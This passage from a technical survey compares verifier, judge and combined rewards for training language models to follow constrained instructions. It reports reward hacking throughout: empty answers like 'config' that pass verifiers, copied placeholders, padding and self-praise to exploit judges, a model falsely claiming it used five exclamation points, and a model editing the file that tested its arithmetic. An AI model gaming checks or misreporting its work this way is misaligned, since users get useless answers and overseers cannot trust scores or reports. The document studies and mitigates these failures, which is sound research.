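This seems to conflict with the case for partial credit in verifier training, where an all-or-nothing reward often gives every response in a group zero. Which reward works better probably depends on how often the model succeeds. Before training, these three models already met every IFEval constraint on roughly 70% to 83% of prompts, so many groups would contain both successes and failures. A model that almost never succeeds would benefit more from partial credit.

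*Rubrics to Tokens* also tried to reduce the ambiguity directly. A second model predicts which words in an answer meet or break each constraint, and training adjusts those words more. If a stray comma breaks a ban on commas, most of the penalty falls on that comma. Adding this method to the all-or-nothing reward raised IFEval scores by another two to three points on all three models and increased training compute by 8.5%.

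Another option is to keep the criteria but change how they are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on a weighted sum of criterion scores made answers less appropriate, although their rubric scores rose. Grouping the criteria into units that an answer must satisfy in full recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge read all the criteria together and give one score recovered nearly 40%. Together with RLCF's results, this suggests that a judge benefits from seeing explicit criteria but doesn't always need to score them one at a time.

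### Adding constraints as the model improves

A rubric reward is uninformative if all the answers to a prompt are equally good. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by scoring eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 3,891 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The eight scores were identical for only 2% of the prompts, but their standard deviation was below three points for a quarter of the prompts. Much of such a small spread could be random variation in the judge's scores, which GRPO would magnify by dividing by the standard deviation.

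Their method makes easy prompts harder. Before each pass through the data, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, acts as a tutor and compares two of the current model's answers to each prompt. If it finds no difference in quality, it adds a constraint to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric, keeping the original request and criteria. Qwen3-8B also serves as the judge.

| Training | FollowBench | AdvancedIF, single messages | InFoBench |
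|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 13.1 | 72.3 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 38.6 | 14.0 | 73.5 |
| Constraints added to all prompts | 39.7 | 14.0 | 72.7 |
| Constraints added to a random 28% | 40.6 | 14.6 | 73.3 |
| Constraints added where the tutor saw no difference | 40.9 | 15.1 | 73.6 |

The tutor's version scored highest on all three benchmarks, but choosing prompts at random achieved about two thirds of its average gain over fixed prompts. The remaining gap is equivalent to about two of the 402 AdvancedIF prompts. Adding constraints to some prompts evidently helps more than adding them to all, but there is little evidence that the tutor picks the right prompts.

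The method adds fairly little compute. Rubric scoring already needs 40 to 80 judge calls per prompt to score eight answers on five to ten criteria each. The tutor adds one call and two answers per prompt on each pass, and total training time rose by 15%.

Generated constraints can also require information the model doesn't have. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user wants a friendly email reminding an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note. All eight answers scored 100, so the tutor added a requirement that the email name the policy, although the user had never given its name. One answer then used the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" and kept its score of 100 on the original criteria, while another told the employee to ask a supervisor and scored 60.

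## Where verifier rewards and judge rewards disagree

A verifier and a judge can each accept an answer that the other would reject. These disagreements can matter more in training than either scorer's average accuracy, because the model learns to write whatever is rewarded.

### The four cases

In one IFBench prompt, the model must explain what a short Python function does without repeating any word more than five times. Yoon and colleagues print one model's answers before and after training on verifier rewards, and both pass the verifier. The earlier answer explains in three sentences that the function builds a configuration class from another function's parameters, and a judge rates it 7 out of 10. The later answer is just "config", which the judge rates 1.

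The bottom row of this table adds two invented answers that fail the verifier.

| | Judge approves | Judge disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | A correct explanation in three sentences | "config" |
| Verifier fails | A fuller explanation that uses "the" eight times | "It sorts a list", written six times |

The choice of reward makes no difference to the correct short explanation or to the repeated nonsense. But a verifier reward makes "config" more likely and a judge reward makes it less likely, while the reverse is true of the fuller explanation. This can happen without either scorer being mistaken, because the fuller explanation may well be the most informative of the four and it also breaks the rule.

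He and colleagues give an example of an answer that a verifier would fail but that training on a judge's reward encouraged. The user asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. When an untrained judge supplied the reward, the model wrote an invitation with 14, added a false note that it had used five, and then rewrote the invitation several times. When the reward came from a judge that He and colleagues had fine-tuned, the model's invitation had no false note but still had ten exclamation points, so a one-line verifier would fail both answers.

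### Auditing a trained model

The training reward can't reveal such problems, because it rises whether or not the answers improve. Auditing for them requires comparing answers to the same prompts from before and after training.

One useful approach, taken by Pyatkin and colleagues, is to remove the constraint from each prompt and have a judge rate how well the answer fits the rest. The verifier then measures only compliance, leaving everything else to the judge. But the judge can't tell why an answer looks odd. If the constraint was to write every third word in French, an answer that follows it perfectly will seem broken. Yoon and colleagues also rate answers against the request alone, but their judge's instructions still mention conformity to constraints, which may add some noise.

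It also helps to group prompts by the verifier's result before and after training, since an overall average hides the difference between groups. On fail-to-pass prompts, the model has learned to meet the constraint, and doing so may make the answer somewhat worse. On pass-to-pass prompts, it met the constraint both times, so the constraint does not explain why the later answer is worse.

Length and repetition can be measured without a judge. A simple measure of repetition is the share of distinct pairs among all pairs of neighbouring tokens. If each word is one token, "sunlight leaves sunlight leaves sunlight" has four pairs, of which two are distinct, so it scores 0.5. Both measures are useful because answers can degenerate by becoming too short or by becoming long and repetitive. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, verifier rewards cut Qwen3-1.7B's average answer from 485 tokens to 152.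 Adding a bonus for predictable wording raised the average to 1,677 tokens and lowered the share of distinct pairs from 0.713 to 0.177.

### How verifier rewards changed the answers

Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers from before and after IF-RLVR, with the constraints removed from the prompts. The trained model satisfied more constraints, but its answers got lower ratings on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. This fits the fall in Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3, because that benchmark uses ordinary requests.

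Their extreme example is a maths problem. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and each yuan off the price sells 25 more pots. The user asks which price cut gives the highest profit (the answer is 19.6 yuan). The prompt also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords. The model's answer just repeats the five required words in bold, with no arithmetic. Training probably didn't remove the ability to solve the problem, since the trained Tülu 3 still scored 83.2 on the school maths problems in GSM8K, down from 84.3.

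Yoon and colleagues measured the same trade-off in five model settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

| Measure | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, average of five settings | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Response quality out of 10, average of five settings | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| Constraint satisfaction, Qwen3-1.7B | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality out of 10, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.98 | 2.16 |

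Quality fell by 2.05 points on fail-to-pass prompts and by 1.26 points on pass-to-pass prompts. The biggest gain in satisfaction and the biggest loss of quality both came on word-level constraints, where the models had done worst before training. Answers to those prompts also became much shorter, and leaving things out is an easy way to avoid a forbidden or repeated word.

These models were trained on constraints alone, which may exaggerate the problem. The OLMo 3 family is closer to normal practice, because its reinforcement learning also covered maths, code and chat. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after that stage, and in every pair the later checkpoint satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers. The comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible, and it doesn't show that the models became worse in general.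 In the Instella-MoE report, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose during the same stage, so the damage may be mostly limited to prompts with constraints like those in training.

Leading models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues had three judges rate these models' answers to IFBench requests with and without the constraints. All the models did well without the constraints. Adding constraints lowered their ratings, and the ratings fell furthest for the models that satisfied the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the verifier but scored 2.00 with the judges.

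The leading Claude models may have scored so low on IFBench in May 2026 partly because they favour a good answer over an awkward constraint, which loses points on that benchmark. Comparing different companies' models gives weaker evidence than a before-and-after test, since the models differ in many other ways. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen similar differences among four older models. The correlation between satisfying the constraint and receiving a higher judge rating was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B.

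The problem extends beyond word counts and keywords to unit tests. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. They instructed the model to correct the code and not to rewrite everything from scratch. The model became much better at passing the tests, but did so by rewriting programs wholesale. The tests checked only whether the program worked, so ignoring the instruction not to rewrite had no effect on the reward.

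### Whether the loss of quality is real

One objection is that some constraints make any answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. No model could write that as well as an ordinary summary. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand to exclude prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, but a prompt can pass that check and still force a clumsy answer.

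This probably explains some of the 2.05-point loss on fail-to-pass prompts, but it is a poor explanation for the 1.26-point loss on pass-to-pass prompts, where the untrained model had already met the same constraints with better answers. Much of the fail-to-pass loss also seems avoidable, since a modified reward in the same paper reduced it to 0.28 points. However, that reward also raised constraint satisfaction less, so its newly passing prompts may have been easier.

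The other objection is that language models produced the quality ratings. Judges have often favoured long answers, and the trained models wrote shorter ones, so some of the decline in ratings could come from this bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies training on lists of criteria, notes that a gap between the training reward and an independent judge's scores suggests reward hacking, but that the judge's own errors may change as the model's answers change.

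Benchmarks with specific criteria depend less on a judge's general taste, and on those IF-RLVR beat its starting model in only 14 of Yoon and colleagues' 45 comparisons. The utility score on ComplexBench, which covers whether answers are useful and factually correct, fell in all five model settings, by 0.7 to 10.2 points. More surprisingly, the lexical score also fell in all five, by 1.1 to 7.8 points, even though training had rewarded following constraints on word usage. These benchmarks also use LLM judges, but a short answer that fails a specific criterion has usually left something out.

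Yoon and colleagues also report a measure that involves no judge. They computed how probable the original model would find each answer if it saw only the request:

ℓ = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ ln p(token | request, earlier tokens)

For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 before training to −5.91 after it, so the geometric mean token probability dropped from about 22% to 0.3%. Some decline is natural, because a list of required keywords is unlikely under a model that isn't given the requirement, but a drop this large shows that the answers had moved far from anything the original model would write in reply to the request.

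These results are good evidence that verifier rewards made answers worse, but they show less clearly how much worse. Human ratings would give a better estimate. The extreme cases don't need rating, since "config" plainly explains nothing, but it matters how often a model writes such answers.

### Trap instructions

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) counts the shortcuts models take to pass a verifier by using trap instructions, which it calls trip wires. Each trap pairs an instruction that has a tempting shortcut with a program that detects the shortcut. For example, a prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and illustrates the format with the word "title" inside the brackets. A verifier that checks only for the brackets will pass a model that copies the illustration, so the trap's program searches for that exact copy.

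The programs look for four kinds of shortcut: copied placeholders, lists of dummy items, trivial repetition to reach a required count (such as "p p p"), and copied section markers. The result is a single rate:

hack rate = traps on which the answer matches at least one shortcut / all traps

Guo and colleagues ran the traps throughout training but did not include the results in the reward. If they had rewarded the model for avoiding the detectors, it might have learned to avoid those particular patterns and found others.

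When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on rewards from scripts alone, its hack rate peaked at 65.7%. A KL penalty did not prevent high rates, but having a language model also check that the answer served the user's intent reduced the rate to 7.6%. IFEval scores did not reveal the problem, since one model trained without the intent check reached 90.0% despite frequent hacking.

The paper's sample answers resemble Pyatkin and colleagues' flower shop example. In one, the user supplies a text about sport in Plymouth, asks which British Basketball League team is based there, and requires at least two placeholders in square brackets, such as [author]. The answer in the text is the Plymouth Raiders, but the model's two-sentence reply contains ten placeholders, including [team], and never mentions the Raiders.

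Traps detect only the shortcuts that someone anticipated. The answer "Config" matches none of the four patterns, so a model could write many such answers without raising its hack rate. A detector can also flag a legitimate answer, such as a letter template that includes "[name]" because the user asked for a template. Because the instructions are designed to elicit shortcuts, the rate is more useful for comparing training runs than for estimating how often users will see an empty answer.

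### How judge rewards changed the answers

Training on a judge's reward often has the opposite effect on length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. To check whether the rewards were deserved, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same criteria.

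The exploitation rate covers criteria that the judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. It is the share of this new credit, weighted by the importance of the criteria, that all three stronger models reject.

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

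GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, wrongly credited only 10.3% of the medical criteria on answers from the untrained model, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of the problem that emerged in training. Training favours answers that benefit from the judge's mistakes, so those mistakes made up a much larger share of the credit the model gained. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its training reward kept rising.

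The better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, solved only part of the problem. The three strong models preferred the medical model trained with it to the original on 85.8% of prompts when given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when not given them. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

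The criteria are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. A model can therefore get a higher reward by adding material, and the trained model's answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

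Here, strong judges given no criteria preferred the shorter answers, although their instructions did ask about conciseness. This makes it somewhat less likely that a bias toward long answers explains most of the decline that Yoon and colleagues measured.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a second judge. They put the criteria in the model's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the model when the criteria are removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the criteria require. In each of the four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the strong models' scores. The training judge's score did not signal this peak in the GPT-4o-mini runs.

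Some effects of a judge's preferences don't show in any single answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, rewarding each story that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred to a human's. The model won more comparisons, even when GPT-5.5 was the judge. But across 200 stories, features such as genre, tone and pacing varied less than in the human stories. Each story might be good on its own, so an audit for this fault has to compare many answers.

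Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. So Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct and added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. They counted hacking as starting once the bonus had become a large part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

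| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | IFBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench. Training without a planted preference raised that score slightly, while training with any of these three preferences lowered it. As the biased reward rose, the score from the judge without the bonus levelled off or fell.

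The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers showed the feature during the first 60 steps, and is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers. Hacking started earlier when it was, presumably because ordinary training was already making the feature more frequent. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took four times as long as the specific words to emerge, but it eventually did the most damage. A fourth preference, for phrases of blessing, had no effect on this dataset, perhaps because the model rarely wrote them.

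A bonus of this size is probably larger than most natural biases, so the experiment shows how hacking develops but doesn't measure how common it is. It also shows a risk in checking one judge with another. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained to praise itself scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. On IFBench, which uses verifiers, the self-praising model scored almost ten points lower than the other.

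## Combining the signals to keep answers useful

A verifier that rewards "config" and a judge that rewards self-praise fail on different answers, so a reward that uses both should be harder to exploit than either alone. Each remedy that researchers have tried either gives up much of the gain in constraint satisfaction or needs a second model running throughout training.

### A bonus from a reward model

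Pyatkin and colleagues kept the verifier reward V and adjusted it according to a score S from an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 project.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| V > 0 and S > 7 | V + 1 |
| V > 0 and S ≤ 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V = 0 | V |

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of examples. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus, even if it is well written.

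| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier rewards alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier rewards with the bonus | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The bonus prevented most of the drop in the AlpacaEval score, but the model kept less than half of the IFEval gain and less than a quarter of the IFBench gain. Shorter training may partly explain the smaller gains. The run with the bonus lasted 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt, whereas the main recipe used 16 answers and typically ran for 2,000 steps.

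The size of the bonus may matter too. An answer above the threshold earns 1.5 more than one below it, and V adds up the credit for each constraint. If each constraint is worth one point, an accurate but flat explanation of photosynthesis that meets all three hard constraints earns 2.5, while a charming one that breaks only the word limit, at 103 words, earns 3. Training then favours breaking the limit. Keeping the difference in bonus below the value of one constraint would avoid this.

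The bonus also leaves some reward for empty answers. With one constraint, "config" earns 0.5 and a good explanation that breaks the constraint earns 0. If "config" is the only answer in its group to pass, training makes that answer more likely.

### An intent check

Guo and colleagues removed that reward with a check called IntentCheck:

reward = (all verifiers pass) AND (the judge accepts every soft constraint) AND (the answer fulfils the user's intent)

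The result is 1 or 0. For the last part, a judge reads the instruction without its strict constraints and checks the answer for missing components, contradictions and safety problems. Any one of these fails the answer, so "config" should score 0.

Training with the check raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's strict IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7, while a model trained without it scored 90.0. Some of that six-point gap probably came from answers that passed the verifiers but had little content, since the model trained without the check often took shortcuts on the trap instructions. Guo and colleagues' main comparison shows the hack rate falling from 14.5% to 7.6%, a much smaller drop than the 65.7% peak under scripts alone would suggest.

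The check did little harm elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over 12 general benchmarks went from 66.95 to 67.18. Its score on WildBench, which uses real user requests, rose from 18.3 to 30.7, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both judged that test and supplied the training rewards, so the gain may partly reflect what that model scores highly.

Running the judge took eight extra GPUs, as many as training the 7-billion-parameter model. With a smaller judge, also of 7 billion parameters, the hack rate stayed nearly as low and IFEval reached 81.9, but the general average fell by more than two points.

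To suit this all-or-nothing reward, Guo and colleagues also selected prompts by difficulty. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each prompt eight times and kept the prompts for which one to four answers passed. They discarded 10,772 prompts for which none passed. Without this selection, the final IFEval score was 79.1.

### Putting the verifier first

Multiplying the two scores is a softer version of the same idea. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell human-written outputs from the trained model's, and used its estimate D that an output was human:

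reward = (1 if the verifier passes, otherwise 0) × D

They tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its solution. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them worked much worse, because the model still got the verifier's part of the reward when it cheated. In bug fixing, where small edits are easy to learn, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

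This method needs examples of good outputs. The bug-fixing data contained 22,000 human fixes, but human answers that nest brackets five levels deep or use only words of prime length would be much harder to collect.

A third way to combine the scores is by rank. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, sort each group of answers by the verifier's result and use a learned score only to order answers with the same result. An answer's advantage depends on its rank among the G answers in the group:

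A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

With eight answers and no ties, the best gets +2, each lower-ranked answer gets 0.57 less than the one above it, and the worst gets −2. On seven maths benchmarks, this method averaged 42.1%, compared with 37.4% for verifier rewards alone and 39.5% for the best of three weighted sums. These results come from one training run per method.

Ranking limited the damage from a flawed learned score but did not prevent it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained with ranking for three times as long, the learned score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers nearly doubled in length, while accuracy fell by half a point. With a simple sum of the two rewards, the learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

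The method is less attractive for constraints on text. In maths, an answer that passes the verifier has the right final result, which is most of what the user wants. A word limit tests very little about the content, yet "config" would still rank above every good answer that failed it. The method also does nothing to offset verifier errors, so an answer that a faulty word counter rejects ranks below every answer that it accepts.

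*VERIF* has the opposite weakness. It averages the code and judge scores, so an answer that breaks a hard constraint can still earn half the reward. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever the verifier's score is zero, and using the verifier for every property that a rule can check exactly. This advice comes from code generation, but it also reduces the judge's work on text. If a quarter of 512 answers pass the verifier, the judge has to read only 128.

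### A stronger KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to raise β, the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. This requires no judge or new data. Yoon and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 0.05 with Qwen3-1.7B. The penalty preserved quality mainly by preventing the model from learning much. At 0.05, response quality was back at its original 3.98 out of 10, but constraint satisfaction had risen only from 22.22 before training to 23.00.

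A KL penalty discourages any departure from the original model, including those that a constraint requires. It is also computed token by token, whereas whether an answer is empty or cheating depends on the whole answer. Damani and colleagues argue that a cheating answer can consist mostly of ordinary tokens and so incur little penalty. In their arithmetic task, training on verifier rewards produced cheating more than 96% of the time at all three penalty weights they tried.

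### The term that verifier rewards leave out

Yoon and colleagues propose a different correction, called Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF). Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the best answer is the one that maximises

ln p(c | x, y) + ln p(y | x)

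The first term concerns whether the answer meets the constraints, and the verifier reward stands in for it. The second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. Verifier rewards don't measure this second term, so "config" can score highly by meeting the constraint, even though hardly anyone would write it to explain a function.

A frozen copy of the original model can estimate the second term. CALIF uses ℓ, the answer's average log-probability per token given only the request. A sum would penalise every additional token and so favour short answers.

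Yoon and colleagues tried adding a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) for answers that met at least one constraint. Satisfaction rose to 36.78, but quality fell to 1.91, below the 2.16 from verifier rewards alone, because the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

Repeating text is an easy way to raise its average probability. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that even one earlier occurrence of a sentence usually makes the model more likely to write it again, and further repetitions strengthen the effect. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured the same pattern in eleven newer models, including Qwen3-1.7B, by repeating texts up to 200 times. For 71% to 100% of the texts in their tests, every token in the last ten repetitions had a probability of at least 90%.

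Suppose a 20-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model then adds 80 tokens of repetition that average −0.05. The overall average rises to −0.34 and the bonus more than triples, from 0.022 to 0.071, although the repetition adds no information.

### CALIF's two bounds

CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model writes two answers for each prompt, one to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The frozen model then scores the likelihood of both answers given only the request. The first answer gives the lower bound ℓ₀, and the second gives the upper bound ℓ₁. The reward for a new answer that meets a share r of the constraints is as follows.

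| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ < ℓ₀ | r | It may answer the request worse than the original model did |
| ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ | r + 0.1, if r > 0 | It resembles a normal answer to the request |
| ℓ > ℓ₁ | 0 | It is suspiciously predictable |

Sometimes ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, which leaves no range for the bonus. The answer then earns r up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original model's answer has an average log-probability of −1.25, which can serve as ℓ₀ for illustration. Suppose ℓ₁ is −0.60 and all three answers below meet the constraint. The first two answers' likelihoods are real, and the third answer is invented.

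| Answer | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of explanation and a remark about emojis | −5.05 | 1.0 |
| A full explanation of time dilation and length contraction | −0.84 | 1.1 |
| One sentence, repeated 50 times | −0.10 | 0 |

The judge rated the first answer 2 and the second 7. Even a reward difference of 0.1 matters, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If four answers in a group of eight resemble the first and four resemble the second, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same gap as if half had failed outright. This probably explains why CALIF preserved quality with every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.0.

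The standard bonus also cannot outweigh a constraint, because the training prompts have at most five constraints and each is therefore worth at least 0.2. The upper bound is much harsher, because an answer that crosses it loses its whole reward even if it meets every constraint.

### What CALIF gains and gives up

Averages over five model settings show the trade-off.

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
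|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier rewards alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level and achieved about 43% of the gain in satisfaction. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared answers from the two trained versions, CALIF won 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win. On three benchmarks with specific criteria, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 for verifier rewards alone. Three of the five exceptions were losses of less than a point on ComplexBench's utility score, so CALIF seems to have preserved usefulness without adding to it.

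Removing either bound from the Qwen3-1.7B run brought back one of the two failures.

| Reward | Satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
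| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, very short and unlikely answers also earn the bonus, so it no longer encourages a proper answer. Without the upper bound, answers become longer and more predictable, but the damage is milder than with the direct bonus, which keeps growing with likelihood.

Each bound normally comes from a single random answer, which may make it unreliable. To test this, Yoon and colleagues sampled eight answers for each bound and used the edges of 95% confidence intervals to make the range narrower or wider. Quality stayed similar, at 4.04 with the narrower range and 4.00 with the wider one, as did satisfaction, at 28.67 and 30.67.

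The method adds little computation. Before training, it generates two extra answers per prompt, about 6% of the 32 that the model generates per prompt over four passes through the data. During training, the frozen model processes each finished answer at most once more, which is far faster than having a judge write a verdict.

CALIF's main assumption is that the original model already answers requests well. Its bounds measure how closely an answer resembles that model's answers, so a fluent but false answer can get the bonus, and a correct but unusually plain one can score above ℓ₁ and get no bonus. The lower bound may also be too high for difficult constraints. If the original model ignored a rule about prime-length words, ℓ₀ reflects ordinary prose, and an answer that obeys the rule will probably fall below it, which could explain some of the drop in constraint satisfaction. The largest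 model that Yoon and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models make the same trade-off.

### CALIF against a judge bonus

Yoon and colleagues tested using a judge to decide the bonus instead. They added the same 0.1 when an answer met at least one constraint and the judge rated it above that judge's average over the training data. The judge was either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the table, the AdvancedIF and FollowBench columns give the percentage of answers that met every requirement.

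| Model and source of the bonus | IFBench | Quality | AdvancedIF | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 32.9 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, itself as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 28.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 | 46.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, itself as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 | 44.2 | 70.0 |
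| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 | 46.9 | 66.1 |

CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. The judge bonus gave higher quality ratings in three of four cases, but it had an advantage on that measure because the training judges used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation.

The comparison also handicaps the judges because CALIF sets its bounds separately for each prompt, while each judge had one threshold for the whole dataset. Every answer to a hard prompt might fall below that threshold, and every answer to an easy one might exceed it, so the bonus would not distinguish between answers to the same prompt. A threshold for each prompt, or a stronger judge, might reverse some of these results, but CALIF would still have the clearer advantage of working without a judge.

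### Choosing a signal

A cheaper judge can increase the risk of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their two training judges by how often each agreed with the majority of a panel of stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed 76% to 82% of the time, and the model being trained increasingly exploited its errors. The more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. Specific defences also help, such as the criterion that He and colleagues added against answers that evaluate themselves.

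No experiment has compared all of these signals on the same model and data, so the recommendations below combine results from separate studies.

| Constraints and purpose | Judge cost | Suggested signal | Main risk of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hard, and the format is all that matters | None | Verifiers alone | Low if the verifiers are sound |
| Nearly all hard, content matters, no judge available | None | Verifiers with CALIF | Fluent but false answers |
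| Nearly all hard, content matters, judge available | One call for each answer that passes | Verifiers and an intent check | Answers that mislead the judge |
| A mixture of hard and soft | At least one call for each answer that passes | Code for hard constraints, a reasoning judge for soft ones, and an intent check | Padding and self-praise |
| Mostly soft | High, because the judge must be strong | A judge with criteria that also penalise faults, and code for any hard constraints | High, so a second judge should audit the answers |
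| Any mixture, for selection only | Calls only for answers that pass | Filter with verifiers, then rank with a judge | Low for small N, but rising with N |
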